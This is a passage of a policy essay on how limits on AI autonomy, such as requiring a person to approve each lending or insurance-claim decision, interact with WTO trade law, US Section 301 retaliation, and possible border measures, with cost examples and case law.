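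One such developer, the Chinese company Zhipu, launched GLM-5.2 one day after the withdrawal and promoted it as fully open. Shen (2026), in *Anthropic's AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine*, quotes an analyst who attributed a rise in Zhipu's share price to the opening Anthropic had created. Investors evidently expected customers to switch, but the share price does not show whether they did.

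Usage data don't settle the question. OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers a choice of hundreds of models, counts the tokens, or small pieces of text, that each one processes. Chinese models already accounted for 61% of its tokens in February, according to *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter* (Gülen, 2026). In the week of the order, the four most-used models were all Chinese (Fortune, 2026). The Chinese share was almost unchanged in August, at just over 60%, according to a commentary in Fortune (2026).

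The August commentary also reports that Chinese models' share of tokens processed by American firms on the platform reached a record 58% by mid-July. But American firms had regained access to Anthropic's models two weeks earlier, and the commentary attributes their choice of Chinese models to price and performance. Figures from February and August would not show switching that lasted only for the three weeks of the withdrawal.

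OpenRouter's customers chose a service that makes changing models easy, so they probably switch more readily than a bank that has built one company's model into its systems. Counting tokens also gives the most weight to high-volume work, for which cheap models are especially attractive. A better study would follow firms that used Fable 5 in the days before the order and compare their use of other models with that of similar firms that never adopted it.

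Restrictions may have a lasting effect on trust. *Sovereign by necessity* reports the French president's warning that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. In an opinion article, CEPA, a policy institute, describes European and Asian customers as already looking for less erratic suppliers, but it gives no figures. GovAI suggests that American national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation is. Doubts about a supplier's reliability could therefore affect which country a customer chooses even after a restriction ends, much as the power to suspend CBAM could discourage a steelmaker from building in Europe.

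The June order named two models, so a foreign customer could avoid its effects by switching to GLM-5.2. A limit on how autonomously firms may use AI would still apply to a firm that switched models.

### How to measure leakage from an autonomy limit

None of these studies measures leakage from an autonomy limit, because none counts unsupervised decisions at home or abroad. Researchers may be able to measure it from December 2027, when the EU AI Act's duties for AI that assesses people's creditworthiness are due to begin. The Act exempts AI used to detect financial fraud, so researchers could compare the two types of software within the same bank. If banks moved credit scoring to subsidiaries outside the EU but left fraud detection where it was, the new duties would probably be the cause. The comparison should focus on borrowers outside the EU, because a bank can't avoid the Act by scoring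 borrowers in the EU from abroad.

Even this test might show little leakage only because Article 14 doesn't require anyone to approve each credit decision. A rule like the lender's €6 check would be a much harder test.

Researchers would also need records showing whether a person approved each decision. Banks keep those records in their own logs, and a foreign subsidiary may have no duty to share them. Regulators could ask banking groups to start reporting the numbers before the duties begin in December 2027, so that there are earlier figures for comparison.

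## Trade law and the risk of retaliation

A government that limited AI autonomy by requiring its lenders to have a person approve each decision might want to stop foreign lenders from undercutting them. It could apply the same requirement to foreign lenders, or charge them €6 for each decision that no person approved. Either measure would affect trade, so another government could challenge it at the World Trade Organization (WTO). That government could also retaliate with tariffs without bringing a case, as the United States has repeatedly threatened to do over European digital rules.

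### Goods, services and equal treatment

The WTO's main rules on goods are in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), and those on services are in the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). Under both, a government that gives one member's suppliers an advantage must generally give it to every other member's, a rule known as most-favoured-nation treatment. Both also contain a duty not to favour domestic suppliers, known as national treatment, but it applies much more broadly to goods than to services.

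Under GATT, national treatment applies to imported products in general. A country may charge a tariff on foreign steel at the border, up to an agreed limit, but beyond the tariff it must not tax or regulate that steel more harshly than its own. Under GATS, the duty applies only to services that a country has listed in its schedule of commitments, subject to any conditions it wrote there. The market access duty, which rules out quotas and similar limits, applies on the same terms. A country that never listed credit assessment could legally reserve it for domestic firms.

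Most of what AI produces is a service, such as a credit decision, a translated contract or code. But if an AI agent designs a machine and a factory builds it, the export is a good. GATT fully protects a foreign manufacturer that lets agents work unsupervised, while a foreign lender that does the same has only the protection the importing country promised in its commitments on services, often made in the 1990s.

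Those old schedules don't mention AI agents. A similar gap arose in *China – Publications and Audiovisual Products* (2009). China had opened the distribution of sound recordings to foreign firms and argued that this commitment covered discs but not downloads. The WTO's Appellate Body decided that general terms can cover newer technology. Trager and colleagues rely on this precedent, though they call it debatable whether trade law applies to AI at all.

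If it does apply, a case could depend on how a panel classifies the service. The EU and the United States made broad commitments on computer services, but commitments on cross-border lending are usually narrower. GATS also lets governments regulate finance for "prudential reasons", such as protecting depositors or keeping banks stable. This helps a regulator who fears that unsupervised AI will make reckless loans more than one who wants to prevent unfair refusals, because the treaty's examples don't include protecting borrowers.

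### Rules about how a product is made

GATT's duty of equal treatment covers "like" products. Two identical steel beams are normally "like" even if making one emitted twice as much carbon. Similarly, a buyer may be unable to tell a machine designed by engineers from one designed by an unsupervised AI agent. A measure that treats such products differently because of how they were made is a production-method rule. In 1991 a GATT panel rejected a ban on Mexican tuna that the United States had imposed because the fishing boats killed too many dolphins. GATT's members never adopted the ruling, but many lawyers took it to mean that production-method rules were illegal.

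*US – Shrimp* changed that view. The United States protected sea turtles mainly by requiring shrimp nets with an escape hatch, and it barred shrimp from countries that didn't protect turtles as it did. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained. In October 1998, the Appellate Body held that such a ban could qualify for GATT's exception for conserving exhaustible natural resources, even though it depended on fishing methods abroad.

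The United States still lost because of how it applied the ban. It required every exporting country to adopt essentially the same programme as its own, turned away shrimp from uncertified countries even if the boat had used the required net, and negotiated seriously with some countries but not with the four complainants. After the ruling, it agreed to accept other programmes that protected turtles equally well, and offered to negotiate. Malaysia challenged the revised system and lost in October 2001.

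*EC – Seal Products* went further, because it concerned a moral objection. The EU banned seal products in 2009, largely because many Europeans considered the hunts cruel, but made an exception for hunts by Inuit communities. Canada and Norway complained. In May 2014 the Appellate Body accepted that the ban was necessary to protect public morals, although the hunts took place mostly outside the EU and did Europeans no physical harm. It ruled against the EU on the exception, because the criteria were loose enough to admit commercial hunts and the EU had done more to help Inuit in Greenland use the exception than Inuit in Canada. The EU tightened the exception in 2015.

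The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade forbids technical rules that restrict trade more than necessary. It covers rules on the characteristics of goods and on "related" production methods, but in the seal ruling the Appellate Body didn't decide when a production method is related to a product. This matters for AI because the agreement might not cover a rule on how companies design machines. The agreement doesn't cover services. The line between product and production method is blurrier for services, because a borrower might reasonably regard review by a person as part of the service.

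### Public morals and the necessity test

In *US – Gambling*, the WTO applied the public morals exception to an online service. Antigua and Barbuda, home to many betting websites, complained that American laws against remote gambling shut its companies out. The United States replied that it had never agreed to open gambling to foreign companies. In April 2005 the Appellate Body found that the American commitment on "other recreational services" covered gambling, so a complete ban amounted to an illegal quota of zero.

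The American defence was that remote gambling encouraged money laundering, fraud and betting by children. To decide whether a restriction is necessary for such an aim, a panel weighs four things, which Trager and colleagues list from this ruling and an earlier one on Korean beef:

1. the importance of the public interest at stake
2. how much the measure contributes to its objective
3. how much it restricts trade
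4. whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available

A WTO panel weighs the danger a measure addresses together with how much the measure restricts trade, so a grave danger can justify a severe restriction. The complaining country must suggest a less restrictive alternative, and the defending government must then show why it wouldn't provide the same protection. In the dispute over the US ban on online gambling, Antigua proposed negotiations, but the Appellate Body said that talks with an uncertain result were not a real alternative to a ban.

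A necessary measure can still fail because the exceptions in both treaties begin with a condition that forbids arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries where similar conditions prevail, and any "disguised restriction" on trade. The United States failed to meet this condition because another federal law appeared to let American companies, but not foreign ones, take remote bets on horse races. The shrimp and seal measures failed on the same condition. In each case the judges accepted the government's aim but objected to uneven treatment, which a government can often fix without giving up its policy.

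### Is the EU's carbon charge legal?

The EU can first argue that CBAM breaks no rule. Importers pay the same carbon price as European producers, with a deduction that matches the free permits those producers receive. GATT also allows a charge on imports equal to an internal tax on the like domestic product. But it isn't clear that an emissions permit is a tax, or that a tax on a factory's emissions counts as a tax on its steel. Critics can add that identical beams are like products, so charging more for an Indian beam than for a South Korean one because its production emitted more carbon discriminates between countries.

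If a panel agreed with the critics, the EU would turn to the conservation exception, which is easier to satisfy than the public morals exception because a measure needs only to relate to conservation and operate alongside domestic limits. A 1996 panel ruling on petrol treated clean air as an exhaustible resource, and the EU ETS supplies those limits. A refund for exporters would be harder to defend, because it would remove a carbon cost in the name of conservation, and another government could challenge it as an export subsidy.

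The harder arguments concern unjustifiable discrimination. The EU deducts a carbon price that a foreign producer has paid but not the cost of complying with environmental regulation. *US – Shrimp* suggests that a country should accept foreign policies that work equally well. The EU's best reply is that effective regulation reduces the charge anyway. If a government forces a mill to cut its emissions from 2.5 to 2.0 tonnes per tonne of steel, the importer saves about €38 on each tonne of steel at the first 2026 certificate price. This holds only if the importer declares the mill's verified emissions instead of the country's default value.

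Developing countries also invoke "common but differentiated responsibilities", the principle in the 1992 UN climate convention that all countries should act but richer ones should do more. CBAM charges an aluminium smelter in Mozambique the same price per tonne of emissions as one in Norway would pay under the EU ETS. WTO panels enforce WTO agreements, not the climate convention, but the Appellate Body used environmental treaties to help interpret GATT in the shrimp case. A poor country could argue that its conditions differ so much that identical treatment is arbitrary, though no WTO ruling has settled that argument.

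An exemption for the poorest countries might fit within the WTO's special rules for developing countries. Those rules would not cover the easier terms that the United States has sought, and if American steel received a discount, India could claim the same discount for its own steel under the most-favoured-nation rule. The EU would also struggle to justify the discount on climate grounds.

On 12 May 2025, Russia requested consultations with the EU over CBAM, the first stage of a WTO dispute. It alleged breaches of GATT and of the WTO's rules on subsidies. If consultations fail, the complainant can request a panel after 60 days. No panel has ruled on CBAM, so its legality remains disputed.

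### Applying the same steps to AI

Trager and colleagues conclude that import and export controls on AI products are, at first sight, compatible with trade law. They point to the exceptions for life, health and security, which they think can arguably cover production methods as well as finished products. They consider AI's dangers serious enough to meet the first part of the necessity test. They think controls that reduced the risks would probably meet the rest of the test, largely because the controls would follow internationally agreed standards. Their proposal depends on an international body to set those standards and certify countries that meet them.

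For goods, WTO rules presume that a technical rule is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade if it serves an aim such as safety and follows an international standard. A country that acts alone in requiring a person to approve every AI decision has no agreed standard to follow, so a foreign government can argue that its own method is just as safe. If that government requires lenders to check a random 10% of decisions, as one Utah pilot does for prescription renewals, the importing country would need a good reason to insist on 100%.

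A rule requiring a person to approve each lending decision about a resident treats domestic and foreign lenders alike, so it may not need an exception. A €6 charge on unsupervised foreign decisions is more vulnerable to challenge. Paying it doesn't get anyone's application reviewed, so the government would have to show that the charge changes what lenders do. It could if a foreign lender can review a decision for €2 and prove it did so, because reviewing would then cost less than paying the charge. If officials can't verify the review, the lender owes the charge whether or not it reviews, so the charge doesn't help borrowers.

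Suppose the government also objects to unsupervised decisions about borrowers abroad. Those decisions don't harm its own residents, so a safety argument would be weak. Under *EC – Seal Products*, it could instead argue that its people think it wrong for a machine to refuse someone a loan without human involvement. It would need evidence of this belief, and its own law would have to be consistent. The EU's AI Act, for example, exempts many systems already on the market when its duties begin. If most of those systems belonged to European banks while foreign entrants needed new systems, the exemption could look much like the American horse-racing law.

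Trager and colleagues' conclusion is least helpful to a government whose stated aim is to protect domestic firms. The treaties' exceptions cover morals, health, safety, privacy and several other aims, but not protecting the sales of a lender with higher costs. A government would have a better argument if it said it wanted to prevent leakage, but nobody yet has the evidence it would need to show that unsupervised decisions would move abroad and still cause harm at home.

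Rewriting the law's preamble would not be enough either, because panels also examine how a measure works. If a charge applied only in industries that had lost customers to foreign rivals, and not in those where unsupervised AI was most dangerous, a panel could reasonably see it as disguised protectionism. The legal case is strongest for a limit on dangerous systems, such as agents that can break into computer networks, and weakest for a measure meant to remove a competitive disadvantage, such as the lender's €6 in the opening example.

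### Customs duties on electronic transmissions

Until 2026, a WTO moratorium was another obstacle to tariffs on AI services. Members agreed in 1998 not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, and they kept renewing the moratorium at their ministerial conferences. It ruled out a tariff on a software download, for example, although members never agreed on whether it covered the content or only the act of transmission. It didn't forbid internal taxes such as VAT, or rules about how a supplier must work, such as the human approval requirement. The €6 charge would probably have broken the moratorium if officials had imposed it as a duty on each credit decision arriving from abroad.

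In 2024, ministers meeting in Abu Dhabi extended the moratorium until their next conference or 31 March 2026, whichever came first. That conference, in Yaoundé, Cameroon, closed on 30 March 2026, and the moratorium lapsed. Trade β Blog's *The WTO conference was worse than we expected* (2026) criticises governments for pledging commitment to the system while leading members did nothing to repair it. Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reports that members also failed to reach a decision on the moratorium at a later meeting.

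Some governments have tried to keep the ban among themselves through an e-commerce agreement between 67 members, but its place in the WTO is in dispute. Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) describes objections in July from the four countries in its title, while Singapore and China defended the interim arrangements. Many trade agreements, including those between the EU and the UK and between the United States, Mexico and Canada, also forbid such duties. The EU therefore couldn't put a customs duty on AI services from Britain just because the global moratorium has ended. It would also have to respect its GATS commitments.

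### Why a ruling may not settle the matter

Since 11 December 2019, the Appellate Body has had too few members to hear appeals, because the United States blocked new appointments. A government that loses before a panel can still appeal, and the ruling has no legal force while the appeal is pending. The EU, China and several dozen other members have agreed to use arbitration among themselves instead, but the United States, India and Russia have not. If Russia won a panel ruling against CBAM, the EU could keep it from taking effect by appealing. Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026) traces reform talks back to 2022, and members still hadn't agreed on reforms at the meeting Law360 describes.

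Even a final ruling doesn't guarantee compliance. The United States never opened its gambling market to Antigua. In 2007 it announced that it would withdraw gambling from its GATS commitments, which the treaty allows if a country negotiates compensation. Antigua asked for the right to impose $3.4 billion a year in retaliation, and arbitrators allowed $21 million. A small economy can do little damage this way, since higher tariffs on American goods would mainly hurt its own consumers.

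Governments can also invoke the security exceptions in GATT and GATS, which let a country take action that it "considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, such as an emergency in international relations. The United States argues that no panel can review such a claim. A 2019 panel disagreed, although it accepted Russia's reasons for restricting Ukrainian goods in transit. In December 2022, panels rejected the United States' security defence of its steel and aluminium tariffs. The United States appealed the following month, so the rulings never took effect.

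A country could more credibly invoke trade law's security exception for a limit on AI agents that can attack power grids than for a limit on AI credit decisions. But its trading partner could invoke the same exception to justify retaliating.

### American threats over digital taxes and rules

The United States usually threatens retaliation against foreign digital rules under Section 301 of its Trade Act of 1974, which lets the government impose tariffs on countries whose practices it finds "unreasonable" or discriminatory. This is a looser standard than the WTO's. DW describes Section 301 investigations as President Trump's new way to impose tariffs since the Supreme Court struck down his near-global ones, and says dozens more are coming.

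In September 2020 a WTO panel ruled against tariffs of this kind, finding that US Section 301 tariffs on Chinese goods broke GATT. The United States had argued that the tariffs protected public morals against the theft of technology, but it hadn't adequately explained how taxing the chosen products would do so. The United States appealed in October 2020 and kept the tariffs.

France is the longest test of such threats against a digital policy. On 10 July 2019, the Office of the US Trade Representative opened an investigation into France's digital services tax, which takes 3% of certain revenues from large companies (USTR, 2019). On 2 June 2020, it announced investigations of similar taxes elsewhere (USTR, 2020). That July, the Trump administration announced tariffs on French products, to begin in January 2021. The United States suspended the tariffs before collecting them, but France kept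 its tax. Daily Torch (2026), an advocacy site, presents the talks that followed the tariff announcement as a success for the threat.

The dispute returned in June 2026, when Trump threatened a 100% tariff on French wine and champagne unless France dropped its digital services tax, according to 冯 (2026) in *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税*. Later that month he extended the threat to any country with such a tax, according to CBS News' *Trump vows immediate 100% tariff if countries levy digital services tax*. Canada had already given in after Trump broke off trade talks, abandoning its own tax on 29 June 2025, one day before the first payments were due.

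Threats over regulation have followed the same pattern. In September 2025, Trump raised the possibility of a Section 301 case after the EU fined Google $3.5 billion (Fortnam, 2025, *Trump threatens EU with Section 301 case over Google, Apple fines*). On 23 July 2026, the EU fined Google another €890 million under the Digital Markets Act. The next day, Trump announced an investigation of the EU and predicted "a substantial TARIFF" (Superville and Binkley, 2026, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*). A year earlier, the European Commission had rejected the charge that its digital rules unfairly target American companies (Reuters, *EU rejects Trump's claim of unfair digital rules targeting US tech*).

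The announcement on social media did not itself impose a tariff, and the two governments were also negotiating. *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026), from the American technology think tank ITIF, quotes the US Trade Representative as saying in April that they were discussing the Digital Markets Act "really for the first time ever". ITIF favours preparing a case if those talks fail.

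The United States has gone beyond threats with Brazil. On 15 July 2025 it opened an investigation that covered digital trade and electronic payments (USTR, 2025). A year later it faced a deadline to decide on a 25% tariff, according to *Brazil Tariff Decision Lands Today, With Twenty-Five Percent on the Table* (Mann, 2026). By November 2026 it had taken action against Brazil and was inviting comments on changes to that action (USTR, 2026). However, the investigation also covered ethanol, corruption, patents and deforestation, so we can't tell how strongly the United States would have retaliated against Brazil's digital rules alone.

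None of these disputes concerned a limit on AI autonomy. But many of the largest AI companies are American, and the US government could find such a limit unreasonable even if it treated every supplier equally. Retaliation might then hurt exporters with no connection to AI. Yan Guangpu, a trade expert whom 冯 interviewed, observes that Section 301 actions often extend to areas outside the original dispute. A charge that earned European lenders an extra €50 million a year would not be worth a 25% tariff on €1 billion of European wine.

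Retaliation could also reach European AI firms. In December 2025, the US Trade Representative's office warned that American law permits "fees or restrictions on foreign services", according to Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*. The European companies it named included the software maker SAP and the AI developer Mistral. A US fee on Mistral's services would be a border charge on AI imposed to punish foreign regulation.

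## Border measures for AI and what each would protect

A government that requires people to approve AI decisions has at least five ways to respond to foreign suppliers that skip the approval. It can bar them from its market, certify their home countries, charge them for the missing approval, subsidise approval at home, or restrict the chips and models they need. Insurance claims are a useful test case because insurers already use AI to handle them and some American states require a person to make certain decisions.

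### What it costs to approve a claim

Suppose it costs €1.00 to process an insurance claim with an AI system. The home country requires an employee to approve every decision, which takes three minutes and adds €1.50 at €30 an hour. A claims-handling company in the home country therefore spends €2.50 per claim, while a foreign company that uses the same software without employee approval spends €1.00. The two companies compete for contracts from insurers in both countries.

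Three minutes is realistic for routine work. In early 2022, the health insurer Cigna had internal targets of four minutes for its doctors to decide whether to approve a treatment in advance, and two to five minutes for most drug requests, according to an article carried by PNHP, an American doctors' group. Some of the doctors complained that four minutes was too short to do the job well.

The added cost also depends on how much of the work people already do. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* reports that 49.7% of its German pet insurance claims were processed fully automatically in 2025, so an approval rule would add the full €1.50 to the cost of about half of them. In Australia, Allianz uses seven AI agents to check claims for food that spoiled during power cuts, but an employee then decides whether to pay, according to the company's *How Agentic AI Is Transforming Insurance Claims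 Processing*. An approval rule would therefore add almost no cost there.

Real laws often require a human decision only when a claim is refused. An Arizona law gives a licensed medical professional the final say when a health insurer refuses a claim, according to Becker's *New Arizona law bars AI from final say in denials*. Since July 2026, Iowa has barred insurers from relying on AI alone to refuse a treatment that needs advance approval, according to RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws*. If the home country's rule covered only refusals, and one claim in ten were refused, the average cost of human approval per claim would drop from €1.50 to 15 cents. The calculations below assume the stricter rule that covers every claim.

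### Five designs compared

| Design | What officials measure | Who checks | Leakage it reduces | Leakage it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market-access condition | Whether suppliers follow the rule when they serve home customers | Home regulator | Work moved abroad to serve the home market | Lost exports; AI work behind imported goods |
| Certification of countries | A country's laws and its ability to enforce them | International body | Work moved to uncertified countries for sale to members, including work behind goods | Trade among uncertified countries |
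| Charge equal to the cost of approval | Unapproved decisions and the cost of approving them | Importing country's tax authority | Lost sales in the home market | Lost exports; AI work behind goods outside the charge |
| Support for approval at home | Approvals by home firms | Home regulator | Lost sales at home and abroad | Work that moves because customers won't wait |
| Export controls | Chips and models sent abroad | Exporting country's licensing authority | Relocation of large AI projects | Work that needs little computing or uses open models |

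### A condition on foreign suppliers

The EU's AI Act already applies a condition of this kind. Article 2 covers companies outside the EU that provide or use an AI system if its output "is used in the Union". Recital 22, part of the law's preamble, gives the reason. An EU company could send data to a foreign contractor, have a high-risk AI system process it there, and bring back only the result, so the system itself would never enter the EU.

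A French insurer might hire a foreign company that uses AI software to handle claims. If French law required a person to approve claims decisions, and applied to foreign companies as the AI Act does, the company would need that approval only for the French claims and could leave its other clients' claims to the software. The example is hypothetical because the Act's high-risk insurance category covers different work. *The Commission just drew the high-risk AI line for insurers* (Lehtmets, 2026) describes that category as risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance.

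The condition prevents leakage better than it prevents competitiveness loss. If the foreign company pays its reviewers €6 an hour, three minutes of review cost 30 cents and its total is €1.30 per claim, well below the home company's €2.50. The foreign company may still win the contract, but a person would have approved every French claim, which was the purpose of the rule.

The Act's wording leaves some doubt about its reach. *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope* (2024) notes that the preamble refers to output "intended to be used" in the EU, while the article itself refers to output that "is used" there. A claims company might use AI to assess a fire for a Canadian insurer, which later passes the assessment to its Paris office. The article's wording would cover the claims company, but the preamble's would not, because the company never intended any European use. The article is the binding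 text, so a foreign company could come under the Act because of what its customer did.

A supplier can't avoid the high-risk rules by adding a human reviewer. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the Commission's draft guidelines treat human oversight as a duty for a high-risk system, not as a reason to exempt it. This would rule out the argument that the software only advises the person who makes the decision.

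National regulators enforce most of these duties, but they have little power over a company with no staff or property in the EU. Their best leverage is over the European customer. If the regulator can fine the French insurer for using unapproved decisions, the insurer has a reason to demand records from its contractor.

The condition also has a limited scope. Siegmann and Anderljung put high-risk systems at 5% to 15% of the EU's AI market. The Act exempts people's private use, as well as research and testing before a product goes on sale, except for tests in real-world conditions. It also generally exempts systems released under open-source licences, unless companies supply them for high-risk purposes.

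### Certification of whole countries

A regulator in Paris can't watch every claims office abroad. Trager and colleagues propose instead that an International AI Organization (IAIO) certify countries, rather than companies or AI projects. It would examine whether a country had put agreed standards into law and could reliably enforce them. It would probably also look at results, as the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the international anti-money-laundering body, does when it reviews its members.

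National regulators would still inspect companies. A government without the necessary experts could ask the IAIO to inspect companies on its behalf, but would have to impose any penalties itself. This arrangement would make membership cheaper for small and poor countries. It would also limit the spread of trade secrets, because countries with advanced AI companies could keep foreign inspectors out of those companies.

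As an example of what the standards might require, Trager and colleagues suggest three kinds of licence:

- for developing and releasing models that take more than a set amount of computing to train, such as 10^24 operations
- for the companies that train such models
- for data centres above a certain size, such as 1,000 advanced chips, which could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers

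These licences cover dangerous models and wouldn't require a person to approve insurance claims. The IAIO would need a separate standard for that, which governments would probably find harder to agree on than rules to prevent a catastrophe.

Certified countries would ban imports of goods made using AI from uncertified countries at any point in the supply chain. If a German carmaker bought brakes that the supplier had designed with such AI, other certified countries would refuse the finished car. The ban would therefore cover AI work behind ordinary goods, which a condition on AI services would miss. Certified countries would also stop exporting AI chips, models and other inputs to uncertified countries. A certified country might still be refused these inputs, because governments could keep their other security restrictions.

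A government might be tempted to join the certification scheme but keep buying cheap goods from uncertified countries while other members bore the cost of refusing them. *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack, 2024) compares two ways of handling this. In the basic version, each member chooses whether to restrict trade. In the strong version, a country must put the trade restrictions into its own law before it can be certified. A government that kept trading with uncertified countries would then risk losing its certification and, with it, its access to other members' markets.

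The strong version resembles a climate club, but with an import ban instead of a tariff. It takes more political will to start, and Trager and colleagues acknowledge that if a major market left, others could follow one after another. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest that a few major countries could begin and use access to their markets to attract others.

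Aviation and anti-money-laundering rules offer precedents for checking governments. The US aviation regulator can bar a country's airlines if that country doesn't meet international safety standards. FATF publicly lists countries with weak controls on money laundering, and the share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. But Trager and colleagues caution that it is hard to tell how much money laundering this prevented. Similarly, an AI certificate could show that a country had passed good laws but not that reviewers read the claims.

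Few countries could pass a serious assessment soon. In the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues examined, only 22% of the provisions on general-purpose AI were in binding law, and almost none of the bodies that evaluate AI had the power to act on their findings. The scheme also depends heavily on the United States, because if it stayed out, members would have to refuse goods made with American AI, including many of each other's products.

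Certifying by country is also unfair to careful companies. A claims company in an uncertified country would lose its customers even if it was careful, while a careless competitor in a certified country would keep its customers until its own regulator caught it. The first American shrimp ban failed at the WTO partly because it shut out shrimp caught by careful boats from uncertified countries.

### A charge equal to the cost of approval

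A charge would let foreign companies skip approval if they paid for it:

charge = number of unapproved decisions × cost of approving one

A charge of €1.50 per claim raises the foreign company's cost in the home market to €2.50, the same as the home company's. If the foreign company can have a person review each claim for 30 cents and can prove it, it will do that instead of paying the charge, and the charge will have led to the human check the home country wanted.

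Services don't pass through customs, so the tax authority would have to collect the tax from the home customer. The US Senate's *HIRE Act* (2025), for example, would impose a 25% tax on businesses that pay foreign companies for services benefiting American consumers. If a payment also covered services for consumers elsewhere, the tax would apply only to the American share. Company officers could be required to certify the nature of the payments under penalty of perjury. The revenue would go to retraining and apprenticeships. The law firm McDermott's *HIRE Act would significantly impact outsourcing payments* (2025) reports that an attempt to pass the bill without a recorded vote failed and that the bill's prospects were unclear.

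The bill's method of collection is more useful for AI than its tax rate. A 25% tax on claims would add 25 cents to an unreviewed claim that costs €1.00 and about 33 cents to a reviewed one that costs €1.30, so the company that employed reviewers would pay more tax. The bill also covers only payments made in the course of business, so someone who bought a policy directly from a foreign insurer would owe nothing.

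A percentage tax also shrinks as AI gets cheaper, while the cost of a reviewer's three minutes stays the same:

| Cost of the AI's work | Home cost with approval | Foreign cost without approval | €1.50 charge as a share of foreign cost | Yield of a 25% tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €1.00 | €2.50 | €1.00 | 150% | €0.25 |
| €0.10 | €1.60 | €0.10 | 1,500% | €0.025 |

The charge closes the same €1.50 gap in both rows, but a foreign government would find a 1,500% charge much easier to condemn than a 150% one. The incentive to cheat also grows relative to what the company earns. A company that earns 10 cents per claim could save its customer €1.50 by falsely declaring that a person had reviewed the claim.

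The charge doesn't help the home company in foreign markets. It still spends €2.50 per claim against its rival's €1.00, and if the cost of the AI's work falls to €0.10, it spends 16 times as much as the rival. An export rebate, which the Niskanen Center's *Carbon border adjustment bills* treats as part of a standard border adjustment, would close the gap if the government paid the home company €1.50 for each foreign claim it approved. Unlike a full rebate of a carbon tax, it wouldn't weaken the rule, because the legal duty to approve would remain. But home taxpayers would be paying to protect foreign policyholders.

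The charge would cover claims handling but not finished insurance policies, so a foreign insurer might handle claims without approval and sell cheaper policies to home customers. The saving would be tiny. If one policy in ten leads to a claim, approval adds 15 cents to the cost of each policy, or 0.03% of a €500 policy, far below the 5% cost threshold in the EU's latest extension of CBAM.

Leakage through finished products could be much larger where AI does most of the work. If an agent takes 2,000 steps to write a €20,000 piece of software, and the law requires an approval costing €1.50 for each step, the approvals cost €3,000, or 15% of the price. A border charge that covered only programming services would then push customers towards buying the finished software abroad.

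### Paying for approval at home

The government could instead give the home company €1.50 for every claim that an employee approves. The company's net cost per claim would fall to €1.00 at home and abroad, so it could compete in export markets without a separate rebate. This subsidy would work much like free allocation tied to output. Officials would need records only from companies they already regulate, and foreign governments would have less reason to retaliate than against a new charge.

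For 20 million claims a year, the subsidy would cost €30 million. It could keep work from moving abroad, but it would give foreign companies no reason to add human approval. A domestic insurer could still send its claims to a foreign company that didn't require human approval, perhaps because it answered faster.

A payment per approval also rewards careless reviewing. A company that received €1.50 for a three-minute check could do it in three seconds and keep nearly all the money. The government could instead pay for training, or for software that helps reviewers find the claims most likely to be wrong. That would lower the cost of real checks, though home companies would still pay most of the reviewers' wages.

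### Controls on chips and models

Export controls restrict the supply of AI rather than the sale of its results. A country that makes advanced chips or models could refuse to export them to places that allow unsupervised AI. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes computing power as detectable, because large training runs need a lot of electricity; excludable, because governments can restrict access to chips; and quantifiable, because operations can be counted. These properties make computing power easier to control than human approval, which has none of them.

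But chip controls alone don't let officials see what happens after a sale. Ansari finds that American controls depend on officials being able to verify who uses a chip and for what, detect resale through third countries, and stop restricted customers from renting equivalent computing power. The controls provide none of these abilities. Meters built into chips might help, but Ansari cites an estimate that chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years to deploy them widely.

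Even a perfect meter couldn't show whether a person had approved a claim. A foreign claims company also needs little computing power and can download an open model. Export controls are therefore better suited to keeping large, dangerous AI projects from moving abroad than to protecting domestic claims companies. They also reduce the home country's export sales, and most governments have no leading chipmaker or AI developer to control.

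### Why approval is harder to verify than emissions

Carbon emissions leave physical traces in fuel purchases, electricity bills and the chemistry of steelmaking. However, a claim that a person approved can lead to the same payment, wording and computer activity as one that no person approved, so an inspector has to rely on the company's own records of what a person did.

Even if the records are accurate, they may show little about how carefully people reviewed each decision. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, examined a Cigna system that flagged payment requests in which the treatment didn't match the diagnosis, so that the company's doctors could refuse them. Over two months in 2022, the doctors refused more than 300,000 requests, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said the doctors signed off in batches without opening patients' files. Cigna called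 the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings.

At €30 an hour, 1.2 seconds of review costs one cent. If a foreign claims company could avoid a €1.50 charge with such brief reviews, it would save €1.49 per claim, and its customers would get almost no protection. These approvals aren't necessarily deliberate fraud. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding agent approved 97% of the actions it asked permission to take, and warns that reviewing can become habitual. Most of the actions were probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't show whether users checked them.

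Better records would catch the most obvious cases. The Florida Senate's *CS for SB 794* (2025) would have required insurers to record who refused a claim, when, and on what basis. Time stamps would expose a reviewer who decides hundreds of cases in a minute, but not one who leaves each file open for three minutes while doing something else.

A later Florida House bill, *CS/HB 527*, would have gone further by requiring a qualified person to analyse a claim independently of any AI before refusing it. The bill died in a Senate committee on 13 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *Florida House Bill 527*. If independent analysis took 15 minutes, it would cost €7.50, five times as much as the approval in the example. Officials therefore can't set a border charge until the law specifies what a reviewer must do.

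An inspector could learn more by secretly adding claims with known errors and counting how many the reviewers caught. A reviewer who catches 90 out of 100 is plainly reading the files. But the importing country would need permission to run these tests in a foreign office, and it would have to keep running them after reviewers learned to expect planted errors.

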